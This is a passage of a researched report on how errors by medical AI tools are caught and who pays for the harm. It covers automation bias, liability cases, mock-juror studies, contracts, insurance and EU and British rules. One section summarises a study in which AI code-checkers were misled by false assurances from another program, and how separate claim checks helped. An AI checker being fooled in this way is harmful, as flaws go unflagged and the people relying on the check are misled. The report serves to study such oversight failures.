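A low error rate might even make people check less. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, notes that people generally rely more on more accurate advisers, but that it was unclear whether they respond to an algorithm's accuracy rate in the same way, especially when they have to answer for the decision. Separate rates for each kind of error would be more useful than an average, because a doctor who knew that an AI scribe mostly gets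 drug names wrong would know to check them.

### A second reader, human or AI

If one reader catches half of the errors and a second catches half of the rest, together they catch 75%. The second reader adds much less if both tend to miss the same errors. Skitka also tested two-person crews in which both members watched the same aid. They were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing events the aid missed. A second reader who has not seen the AI's output should do better, but that check can take as much work as doing the task by hand.

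An AI checker is cheaper, but it can also rely too much on a machine. Liu and Gao tested AI models that use notes from another program to inspect code for security flaws. They used 916 pairs of code samples, each with a flawed version and a repaired one, and made some of the notes false. When a note wrongly listed a missing safeguard as present, the models' detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that wrongly listed a safeguard as missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked for the safeguard and found it. In the Nottingham mammogram study, too, the AI's missed cancers misled readers more than its false alarms did.

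Changing the instructions did not reliably make the models more sceptical. It worked better to have the model check each claim against the code in a separate step and then show it the claims that failed. This raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances. With a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been chance. A hospital that uses an AI checker should therefore have it compare each statement in a note with the recording, instead of asking it whether the note looks right. The checker should also search the recording for anything the note leaves out, because AI models are especially poor at detecting omissions.

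### Practice with planted errors

Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. A hospital could run one by planting errors in a few drafts and telling the doctors afterwards which ones they missed. Frequent drills might also improve the catch rate by making errors less rare. But by the figures from the search for tools, a hospital whose scribe errs in 1% of drafts would have to plant errors in about another 9% to cut the share that doctors miss from 30% to 16%. With 10,000 drafts a year, that is about 900 planted errors, and someone would have to make sure that none of them stayed in a patient's record. Occasional drills are more practical, and the hospital could still use them to measure its doctors' catch rate.

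## Who pays after harm: courts, contracts and insurance

If every check fails and a patient is hurt, the patient can sue for compensation. Suppose a second doctor prescribes amoxicillin to the patient whose penicillin allergy is missing from the scribe's note, and the patient has a severe reaction. The patient could sue the doctor who signed the note, the hospital and the scribe's vendor, but would have to prove something different against each. American courts have decided very few such cases. In Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, said there had been no documented American malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim.

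### What the patient has to prove

A patient who sues the doctor for malpractice has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) set out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The duty is rarely in doubt. A jury usually decides whether there was a breach by choosing between the medical experts hired by each side. In the penicillin case, the patient would also have to show that the second doctor would probably have chosen another drug if the note had listed the allergy.

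Courts used to judge doctors mainly by what other doctors customarily did. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, moved towards asking what care was reasonable, even where custom falls short of it. If most doctors skim AI drafts, a doctor who skimmed one could once have cited that custom as a defence, but a jury could now find the custom itself careless.

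The hospital normally pays for its employees' negligence, even if it did nothing wrong itself. But many American doctors are contractors, and in those cases the patient may have to show that the hospital itself was careless, for instance because it never tested the scribe or trained anyone to use it. A hospital would be in an even worse position if a test had shown that the scribe left out allergies and it did nothing.

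The claim against the vendor is usually the hardest to win. Under product liability law, the patient has to show that the scribe's design was defective or its warnings were inadequate, and that this caused the harm. Courts developed this law for physical goods and have not settled whether software counts as a product, although a federal judge in Florida let product claims over the Character.AI chatbot go forward in 2025. One missing allergy does not prove a bad design, since every scribe makes some mistakes. In many states the patient would need to show that a safer design was feasible, which requires experts and the vendor's test results. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review, adds that the cause of an error is hard to establish when nobody can see how the software reached its answer.

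FDA review can help protect a vendor from lawsuits. Federal law blocks many lawsuits under state law over devices that have passed the agency's most demanding review, as the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008. Most AI devices reach the market by easier routes, which generally give less protection. A vendor whose software is exempt from the device rules can't use this defence, because the FDA has set no requirements for that software. In principle, the lighter FDA rules of 2026 therefore leave some vendors more exposed to lawsuits.

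### The learned intermediary rule

The maker of a prescription drug or medical device has to warn of its dangers, but in most states it only has to warn the doctor. The doctor, as a "learned intermediary", decides what the patient needs and passes on the warning. If the doctor ignores an adequate warning, the patient normally can't win a claim that the maker failed to warn.

The vendor of an AI tool has reason to want this rule to apply, because it could warn doctors that its scribe sometimes omits allergies and then argue that a patient harmed by an omission should sue the doctor. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, supports clearer labels for AI devices but told Medical Economics that physicians would still bear much of the risk under this rule.

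The rule concerns only warnings, so a patient can still claim that the design was defective. It also makes most sense when the doctor can act on the warning, which is hard if a tool's faults show up only across many patients. Courts have mostly applied the rule to drugs and devices, so it is unclear how far it would protect makers of software that is legally neither.

### Sampson v. HeartWise

The clearest ruling on a vendor's liability for medical screening software is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in May 2023. Joshua Sampson, who was 29, wanted his heart checked because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. In August 2015 he went to a clinic that licensed a screening program from HeartWise, a Texas company. The clinic's staff gave him several tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them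 into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal.

The report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died on 5 October, and an autopsy found a congenital disease of the heart muscle. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died, and that he did not believe HeartWise had ever received them.

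Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial judge ruled for all of them without a trial. The Supreme Court agreed that her negligence claim against HeartWise failed. Under the licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court concluded that the doctors were responsible for interpreting the tests and diagnosing the patient. HeartWise only had to enter the data correctly and have accurate rules in its software.

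The developer, HeartWise, wasn't liable partly because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, the reason given in Bettelheim's summary of the case. Another reason was that Alicia Sampson had not alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or that its rules were inaccurate, and had no evidence of either. Her own cardiology expert declined to criticise HeartWise. He said that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. The court did accept that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, so a patient with an expert who could point to a flawed rule in the software would have a better case.

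The court also revived her fraud claim against HeartWise over its website. She alleged that the company had falsely advertised a program that could detect and prevent heart attacks, and the court held that a jury could find this had helped persuade her husband to go to the clinic. One justice disagreed, noting that Joshua had written on the clinic's form that he heard about the clinic from his sister. The negligence claims against the doctors also survived, because the doctors had never asked the judge to rule on them. The decision left open whether anyone would have to pay. It suggests that a vendor can use a licence to leave diagnosis to the doctor, but that the licence won't necessarily protect the vendor from liability for what it told the patient.

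### Mobley v. Workday

A vendor has a weaker argument against liability when its customers let the software make the decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that he was rejected every time, often within minutes and often before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

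Workday objected that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 a federal court in California rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", which federal discrimination law counts as an employer. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*.

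In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin went further under California law. She held that a company in Workday's position is directly liable for its own part in the screening, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent should depend on whether its customers were liable. The court was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, and it has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

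A patient could not simply copy Mobley's argument. Mobley relied on laws that expressly cover agents, whereas the parties in the Sampson case agreed that Alabama's malpractice statute did not apply to HeartWise. But who actually made the decision would also matter in a medical case. If a hospital let software clear normal scans without a radiologist, a clause that left every decision to the doctors would not describe what happened.

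Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The Workday rulings give his claim some support, but they are preliminary and about hiring. For medical tools that leave the decision to a doctor, Sampson is the closer precedent, and it mostly favours the vendor.

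### How mock jurors treat doctors who use AI

With so few real verdicts, researchers have tested how juries might react. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. In the first, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 American adults judged two invented lawsuits. In one lawsuit, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. The team randomly varied what it told participants about AI.

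A smaller second experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, gave 282 people a brain-bleed case in which the AI was right and the radiologist overruled it. It varied whether the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result visible, or twice, first without the result and then with it. The table shows the brain-bleed results from both experiments.

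| What participants heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI found it, and participants learned its error rate | Below 72.9% |
| *Second experiment* | |
| AI found it; radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% |
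| AI found it; radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty", and said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that it may arise because people think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

A doctor who fails to catch an AI's error is in the same position as a radiologist who misses a bleed that the AI also missed. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that half of the participants still sided with the patient in that case, which was not significantly different from the group that heard nothing about AI. The software's agreement therefore seems to be little defence. Telling participants the AI's false omission rate, which is the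 share of its all-clear results that are wrong, helped the defence much more, so a hospital's lawyers have their own reason to want its tools' error rates.

When the AI raises an alert, the relevant figure is its false discovery rate, the share of alerts that are wrong. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI tool flags 18 of them along with 82 normal scans. Its false discovery rate is 82%, so a radiologist who dismisses an alert will usually be right. A juror who doesn't know this sees only one alert, which turned out to be correct. But the rate doesn't prove that the radiologist looked carefully, and a careless one would benefit from it just as much.

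Reading the scan twice removed most or all of the penalty, since 52.9% is close to the result without AI in the first experiment. The radiologist missed the same bleed either way, so the participants were rewarding the procedure. Earlier evidence suggests that forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer helps professionals somewhat, so the law might encourage a useful habit. Reading twice also takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026). It is unknown whether a second reading would reduce a doctor's liability when the AI missed the abnormality too.

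Bernstein worries that the penalty will lead to defensive medicine. In the invented example, a radiologist who followed up every alert would order 82 unnecessary tests to find 18 bleeds. Some of this extra testing may be worthwhile, because a missed bleed can be fatal. But a doctor who orders a needless scan is much less likely to be sued than one who wrongly dismisses an alert. Fear of liability therefore pushes doctors to accept the AI's false alarms, but it doesn't help them notice what the AI misses.

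Tacconelli and colleagues found a similar preference for following AI when people judged a treatment decision. Their 1,202 American participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed by chemotherapy after her doctor consulted an AI system and chose either a standard or a nonstandard dose. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had recommended the other dose. For the nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. Following the AI's recommendation therefore raised the score by 0.42 points in both cases, slightly more than the 0.29 points for giving standard care.

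These differences are small, and every average favored the doctor. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found a similar pattern among 2,000 Americans given the same kind of case. Doctors may judge their colleagues similarly. German judges rely on court-appointed experts, and the 248 German physicians surveyed could serve in that role. They gave a doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice a score of 5.31, compared with 6.03 for one who accepted it.

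Mock jurors read a few paragraphs and answer alone online, whereas real jurors hear days of argument from lawyers and experts and then must persuade one another. David Simon, a law professor, told Medical Economics that people are very sceptical of diagnoses from machines, which would suggest that jurors might have some sympathy for a doctor who overruled one. The experiments suggest the opposite, but each tests only one or two kinds of case, and nobody has checked their results against real verdicts.

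### Whether doctors become the crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident, even with little control over what happened. This protects the reputations of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

A 2025 opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum* applied much the same idea to doctors, arguing that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume that the human controls how the technology is used. According to a summary in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), the article cites research showing that people consistently see the physician as more liable than the vendor, the health care organisation or the regulator. Christopher Myers, a co-author, says that doctors have to work out when to trust the AI and when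 to overrule it, often without knowing why it is right or wrong. The article recommends that health care organisations take on more of this work by tracking how each tool performs and telling doctors when it tends to fail.

People don't always blame the person nearest to the machine. *How Humans Judge Machines* found in experiments that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command, which in a hospital would mean towards managers. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes related findings that people forgave machines less than humans after accidents, especially those that caused physical harm. These experiments measured moral judgments, not views on who should pay.

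Sometimes the operator who takes the blame also deserves it. The Sampson case looks like a crumple zone, because the claims over the care itself survived only against the clinic and its doctors. But if the cardiology expert was right, the clinic chose the wrong program for a young man with a family history of heart disease and had every opportunity to choose a better one. Elish's crumple zone idea fits better when the operator could not have found the error, as when a blood test result never reaches the software that recommends a dose.

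The person blamed for an error may not be the one who pays for it. A doctor's malpractice insurer or employer usually pays, but when an American insurer pays on a doctor's behalf, it must report the payment to a federal database that hospitals consult before hiring. Doctors therefore have reason to care about being named in a lawsuit even if they pay nothing themselves.

### What the contract moves

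A vendor can use its contract to reduce what it pays, mainly by disclaiming responsibility, capping its liability or making the customer cover the vendor's losses.

The practice is older than generative AI. In a commentary, Koppel and Kreda (2009) objected that "hold harmless" clauses in health software vendors' contracts shifted liability to doctors, nurses and hospitals, even when these users had followed the vendor's instructions. Vendors justified the clauses by arguing that trained clinicians should be able to spot and correct the software's mistakes. The FDA's exemption for decision support software rests on much the same assumption today.

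Current disclaimers for clinical AI typically assign responsibility to the doctor. In *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, Silvertooth (2026), a psychiatrist who served on expert panels for the Texas Medical Board, gives typical phrases such as "Not a substitute for professional clinical judgment" and "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions." She says the board's reviews examine what the doctor knew and documented, and that nobody accepts the software's terms as an excuse. She advises doctors to read each disclaimer as an instruction, so that "Output may contain errors" means that finding the errors is their job.

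This is sensible advice, but Silvertooth somewhat overstates what a disclaimer can do. The patient never agreed to the vendor's terms, so those terms generally can't stop the patient from suing the vendor. They matter more because the vendor can offer them as evidence that the doctor was in charge, as HeartWise did with its licence, and because they can prevent the doctor or hospital from recovering money from the vendor afterwards.

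A liability cap can be most harmful when an organization that has compensated a victim tries to recover some of the money from its AI vendor. Suppose a hospital pays a vendor $60,000 a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability to the hospital at 12 months of fees, a common formula. The hospital settles a patient's claim for $1 million, and everyone agrees that the software was half to blame. The hospital might recover $500,000 from the vendor without the cap, but with it the hospital recovers $60,000 and bears the other $940,000. For an individual who uses a public chatbot, the cap can be very low. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for American consumers limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

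An indemnity clause can protect either side. If it protects the vendor, the hospital may have to pay even when the patient sues the vendor and wins. Buyers should check which claims the clause covers, because the indemnities that large AI companies advertise have mostly covered copyright claims rather than claims by injured patients. They should also check whether the cap applies to the indemnity. If it did in the example, the indemnity would pay at most $60,000.

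Large hospitals negotiate over this. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that many health systems were in a "standoff" with the leading AI laboratories over who would control AI agents and take responsibility for them. Small practices mostly click "I agree", as Silvertooth says she used to.

### What insurance covers

Malpractice insurers have so far been cautious about AI but not alarmed. Srivastava said in October 2025 that The Doctors Company had no exclusion for AI and would still defend a doctor if AI had played a role in a claim. But she said that, for practices that rely heavily on AI, some insurers were adding special terms that often limit cover to FDA-approved uses and exclude experimental features.

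The FDA doesn't approve decision support tools that the law exempts from review, so a doctor whose insurance policy requires software to be "FDA-approved" could legally use an ordinary exempt tool and find that the policy doesn't cover it. Doctors who use exempt tools should ask their insurer in writing whether "FDA-approved" includes software that needs no approval.

Other kinds of insurance have changed more. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for some other policies, including those that cover professional errors. Malpractice policies are separate, so Verisk's clauses don't remove a doctor's main cover. They matter more to a vendor or hospital that relies on a general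 policy, especially a start-up with few assets.

Insurers could also help catch errors. They pay for the harm, see claims from many hospitals, and can charge less to those that test their tools. According to Medical Economics, some insurers in Europe have begun to set lower coverage limits or higher deductibles for unvalidated tools. American insurers could similarly ask for local test results.

Claims are a poor measure of error, however. Localio and colleagues (1991) found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a malpractice claim. If AI errors follow the same pattern, insurers will see very few of them, and a vendor whose product hurts people without their knowledge will look safe.

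### When no professional reviews the output

Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah raise the question of who pays for harm when no doctor reviewed the renewal. Under the plan announced in January 2026, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the software could then renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor reviewing each one. A pharmacist would still dispense the drug and might notice a problem.

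Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance, and Tanner reports that Utah was considering shared liability. Anderson thinks this may be a sign that more technology companies will accept part of the liability for tools that work with little supervision. They may have no choice, because if no doctor stands between a vendor's software and the patient, the vendor can't easily rely on the learned intermediary rule or argue that a doctor made the final decision.

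The insurer can price the coverage accurately only if it has a good estimate of how often the software causes harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a harmful renewal leads to an average payment of $500,000. If one renewal in 50,000 is harmful, the insurer has to collect $10 per renewal just to cover the payments. If one in 500,000 is harmful, it has to collect only $1. The insurer can't tell from the initial review which rate is closer to the truth. Even if doctors found no harmful errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or one in 83. The insurer would need data on what happened to patients over hundreds of thousands of renewals, including patients who never complained.

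That gives the insurer a reason to demand the monitoring that regulators have mostly not required. But vendors can also see from the arrangement what it costs to remove the doctor. A company that sells the same software but has a doctor sign every renewal can leave much of the liability with the doctor, even if the doctor approves hundreds of renewals a day and catches almost no errors.

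## How European and British rules divide the duties

American law often lets a vendor leave the checking to the doctor who signs, but European Union law gives vendors less room to do that. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides the work of preventing errors between the vendor and the buyer of a "high-risk" system. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties on these systems until December 2027 or later. A new EU law on defective products, which starts on 9 December 2026, will make vendors pay for some injuries even if they were not careless. Great Britain has adopted neither law and relies more on the health service's own rules for buying software.

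### Who does what with a triage tool

The AI Act calls the vendor the provider and the buyer the deployer. Its heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that these make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that already needs an outside assessment, as most medical device software does, or because it keeps such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit.

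Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is on that list even if it makes no diagnosis, according to examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*. Suppose a hospital buys such a tool to help its triage nurses. Articles 9 to 15 set out most of the vendor's duties, and Article 26 covers the hospital's.

| Task | Vendor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Identifies and reduces risks, tests the tool, checks its training data and writes technical documentation | Chooses overseers with the competence, training, authority and support they need |
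| Accuracy | States how accurate the tool should be, how it measured this and what could lower the figure | Makes sure that the patient data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Designs the tool so that nurses can interpret, overrule and stop it | Follows the vendor's instructions, including those on oversight |
| Records | Builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
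| Problems in use | Investigates and corrects them | Stops using the tool if it may be dangerous, and tells the vendor and the regulator |

The hospital must also tell patients that it uses the tool in decisions about them.

The vendor's statement of accuracy resembles the model cards that American records vendors had to supply, but every vendor of a high-risk system must provide one, including start-ups. The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the vendor to report results for particular groups of patients "when appropriate". However, the Act sets no minimum accuracy, and the hospital would learn only how often the tool errs, not how many of those errors the nurses catch, which nobody has to measure.

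The vendor also has a lot of influence over the hospital's share of the work. It can build safeguards into the tool or specify safeguards for the hospital to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* then requires the hospital to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so a vendor that writes demanding instructions could pass on work that a busy emergency department can't do.

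The Act gives an employed nurse no duties, so her obligations still come from national law and professional rules. A doctor who practises alone and buys an AI tool is the deployer and has to do everything in the right-hand column. A hospital that uses a general chatbot for triage might have to do the vendor's work too. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) that a company may take on the developer's obligations if it changes a tool's purpose.

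### Requiring people to resist automation bias

The European Commission's *Article 14* names automation bias. It requires the vendor to supply the tool in a way that enables its overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they question whether it can work.

The duty falls on the vendor, but the hospital controls many causes of the bias. The vendor designs the screen and writes the manual, while the hospital sets each nurse's patient load, hours and training. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the hospital's duty under it to provide trained and supported overseers should include dealing with the bias. That reading is plausible, but no court can test it until the duty takes effect.

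Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a vendor can't comply just by putting a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They would expect measures that make the bias less likely. They are right, since even training about the bias did not help the people in Skitka's experiments notice what the machine had missed.

Enforcement would be difficult even on their reading. Suppose the tool rates a man with chest pain as non-urgent, the nurse agrees, and he has a heart attack in the waiting room. She might have made the same mistake alone, so one wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias. Investigators could give the case to other nurses with and without the tool's rating, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect such re-enactments to cost too much. They think a court would more likely rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the logs. If the logs showed she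 had accepted 40 ratings in two minutes, she probably wasn't checking them. It would still be unclear whether a proper check would have saved this patient.

A vendor might also try to avoid a fine by filling the screen with so many doubts that nurses start to overrule good ratings, which would harm the hospital and its patients.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest the "gold standard" would be to test each organisation's oversight for automation bias, but they doubt that regulators will demand anything so expensive. For a triage tool, such a test need not be very expensive. The hospital could give its nurses a few dozen old cases with known outcomes, include some wrong ratings, and count how many of the wrong ratings the nurses accept.

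The Act demands more than awareness in one area, remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The Act has no such rule for triage.

### When human review reduces the vendor's duties

In the United States, a doctor's ability to review software's reasoning helps exempt the vendor from FDA review. Osborne Clarke explains that under the EU's draft guidelines, however, a system with a purpose listed in Annex III remains high-risk even if a clinician reviews its work, because the AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

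But the Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, and human review can help a system qualify. One of the European Commission's examples is software that listens to an interview with an applicant for public benefits and summarises it for the official who will decide. The software is exempt if the official was present and can check the summary. An AI scribe does nearly the same job for a doctor, and a scribe that only writes notes is probably not on the list anyway. So unless a scribe counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the high-risk duties will not apply in the case of the missing penicillin allergy.

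Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exemption because the vendor decides for itself whether it qualifies, and because a person who is supposed to check the output may accept it without checking. The vendor must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, so a European regulator can at least find out which vendors have exempted themselves. The FDA keeps no such list of exempt decision support software.

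### What the 2026 delay leaves in place

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III. Less than a week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed the start to 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products such as medical devices now has until 2 August 2028. A triage tool can fall into both groups, and would then presumably have to meet the earlier date.

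The EU said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that show vendors how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. These are fair reasons, since vendors can't pass an assessment until someone is ready to carry it out.

The exemption for older systems is harder to defend. A vendor that sells one copy of its triage tool before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk duties, and the hospitals that use it are exempt from theirs too. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly, so vendors have a reason to sell early and then avoid major changes, including ones that would reduce errors. AI products change so often that many vendors will lose the exemption anyway. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not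 their design changes.

Until then, the main protection for patients is medical device law. Osborne Clarke notes that an independent "notified body" must review all devices above the lowest class, as well as the few in the lowest class that are sterile or measure something. Software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients usually falls into a higher class. Its maker must evaluate the clinical evidence, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. A triage tool that ranks patients without assessing them clinically might not count as a device. It would then need no outside review even after December 2027, because the AI Act lets vendors assess most Annex III systems themselves.

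Most of the AI Act's transparency duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These duties do little to catch errors. The duty to train staff could do more, but the EU has weakened it. Vendors and buyers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this. The European Parliament and Council specified that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

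By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where vendors can skip AI Act duties because product law already protects people equally well. It has also proposed changes to device law that could alter how much software needs outside review.

### Paying for harm from defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive's introduction states that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and that an AI vendor counts as the manufacturer. American courts have not settled whether software is a product.

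Vendors may have an argument, though a weak one, that a scribe's note falls outside the directive, which does not treat information as a product. They could compare the note to an Austrian newspaper column that the EU's highest court considered in 2021. The column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Unlike the newspaper, the scribe is software, which the directive explicitly covers, and running that software produced the error.

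The vendor could also argue that its scribe is not defective, since the manual tells doctors to check every draft. But the legal test is the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking foreseeable use into account, and it is foreseeable that some doctors will skim. If the scribe is defective, neither the doctor's failure to notice the error nor a contract can reduce what the vendor owes the patient, although the vendor may try to recover some of the money from the hospital.

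The directive makes these cases easier to prove. If the man with chest pain has a plausible claim, a court can order the triage vendor to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that the court can require the vendor to present it in an understandable form. The court presumes that the tool was defective if the vendor refuses to disclose the evidence, or if the tool broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. It can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The vendor can try to rebut these presumptions.

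The delay to the AI Act makes the presumption about safety rules less useful to patients. Until the high-risk duties start, a vendor does not breach them by failing to design its tool for human oversight, so the patient would have to find a breach of device law or some other rule.

The directive covers death, physical injury (such as a patient's allergic reaction), medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Covington (2025) expects more claims because the directive covers a wider range of losses and includes software. But it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a client who loses a lawsuit because a legal research tool invented a precedent cannot claim under it. For most errors in law, accounting and banking, the vendor's liability will still depend on contracts and other national law.

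### Which countries are late

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. France, Ireland, Austria and four more had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Some may have caught up since, but several will almost certainly be late. Patients in a late country generally can't use the directive against a private vendor and have to rely on the old national law.

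The national laws will also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for the presumption about technical complexity, which may conflict with the directive. Germany will let a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, while Finland will not. The Finnish rule gives AI vendors a stronger incentive to look for hidden weaknesses, for the reasons in Shavell's analysis, but it also makes them pay for faults that no test could have found.

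### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that do require proof of carelessness. It would have helped people sue hospitals and other users of AI as well as vendors. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

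The European Parliament argued over reviving it on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member who had led Parliament's work on the delay, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation.

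Neither side's argument quite addresses the gap that the withdrawn directive was meant to fill. Van Sparrentak's charger example supports the Product Liability Directive, which will soon treat AI software much like a charger. Kokalari is right that companies already face many rules, but the AI Act's high-risk duties have not started, and the Act does not compensate anyone. The withdrawn directive would have mattered most to people whose losses product liability does not cover, such as a job applicant whom an employer's software unfairly rejected. Whether they need a special law depends on how hard such cases are to win under ordinary national rules, and there have been too few cases to tell.

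### Britain's lighter approach

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In the health service, much of the work of catching errors falls to the organisations that buy the software. NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, first published in April 2025, tells these organisations to assess a scribe's safety before they use it, train their staff and keep monitoring it. It also warns that they may still be liable for claims and advises them to settle responsibilities in the contract.

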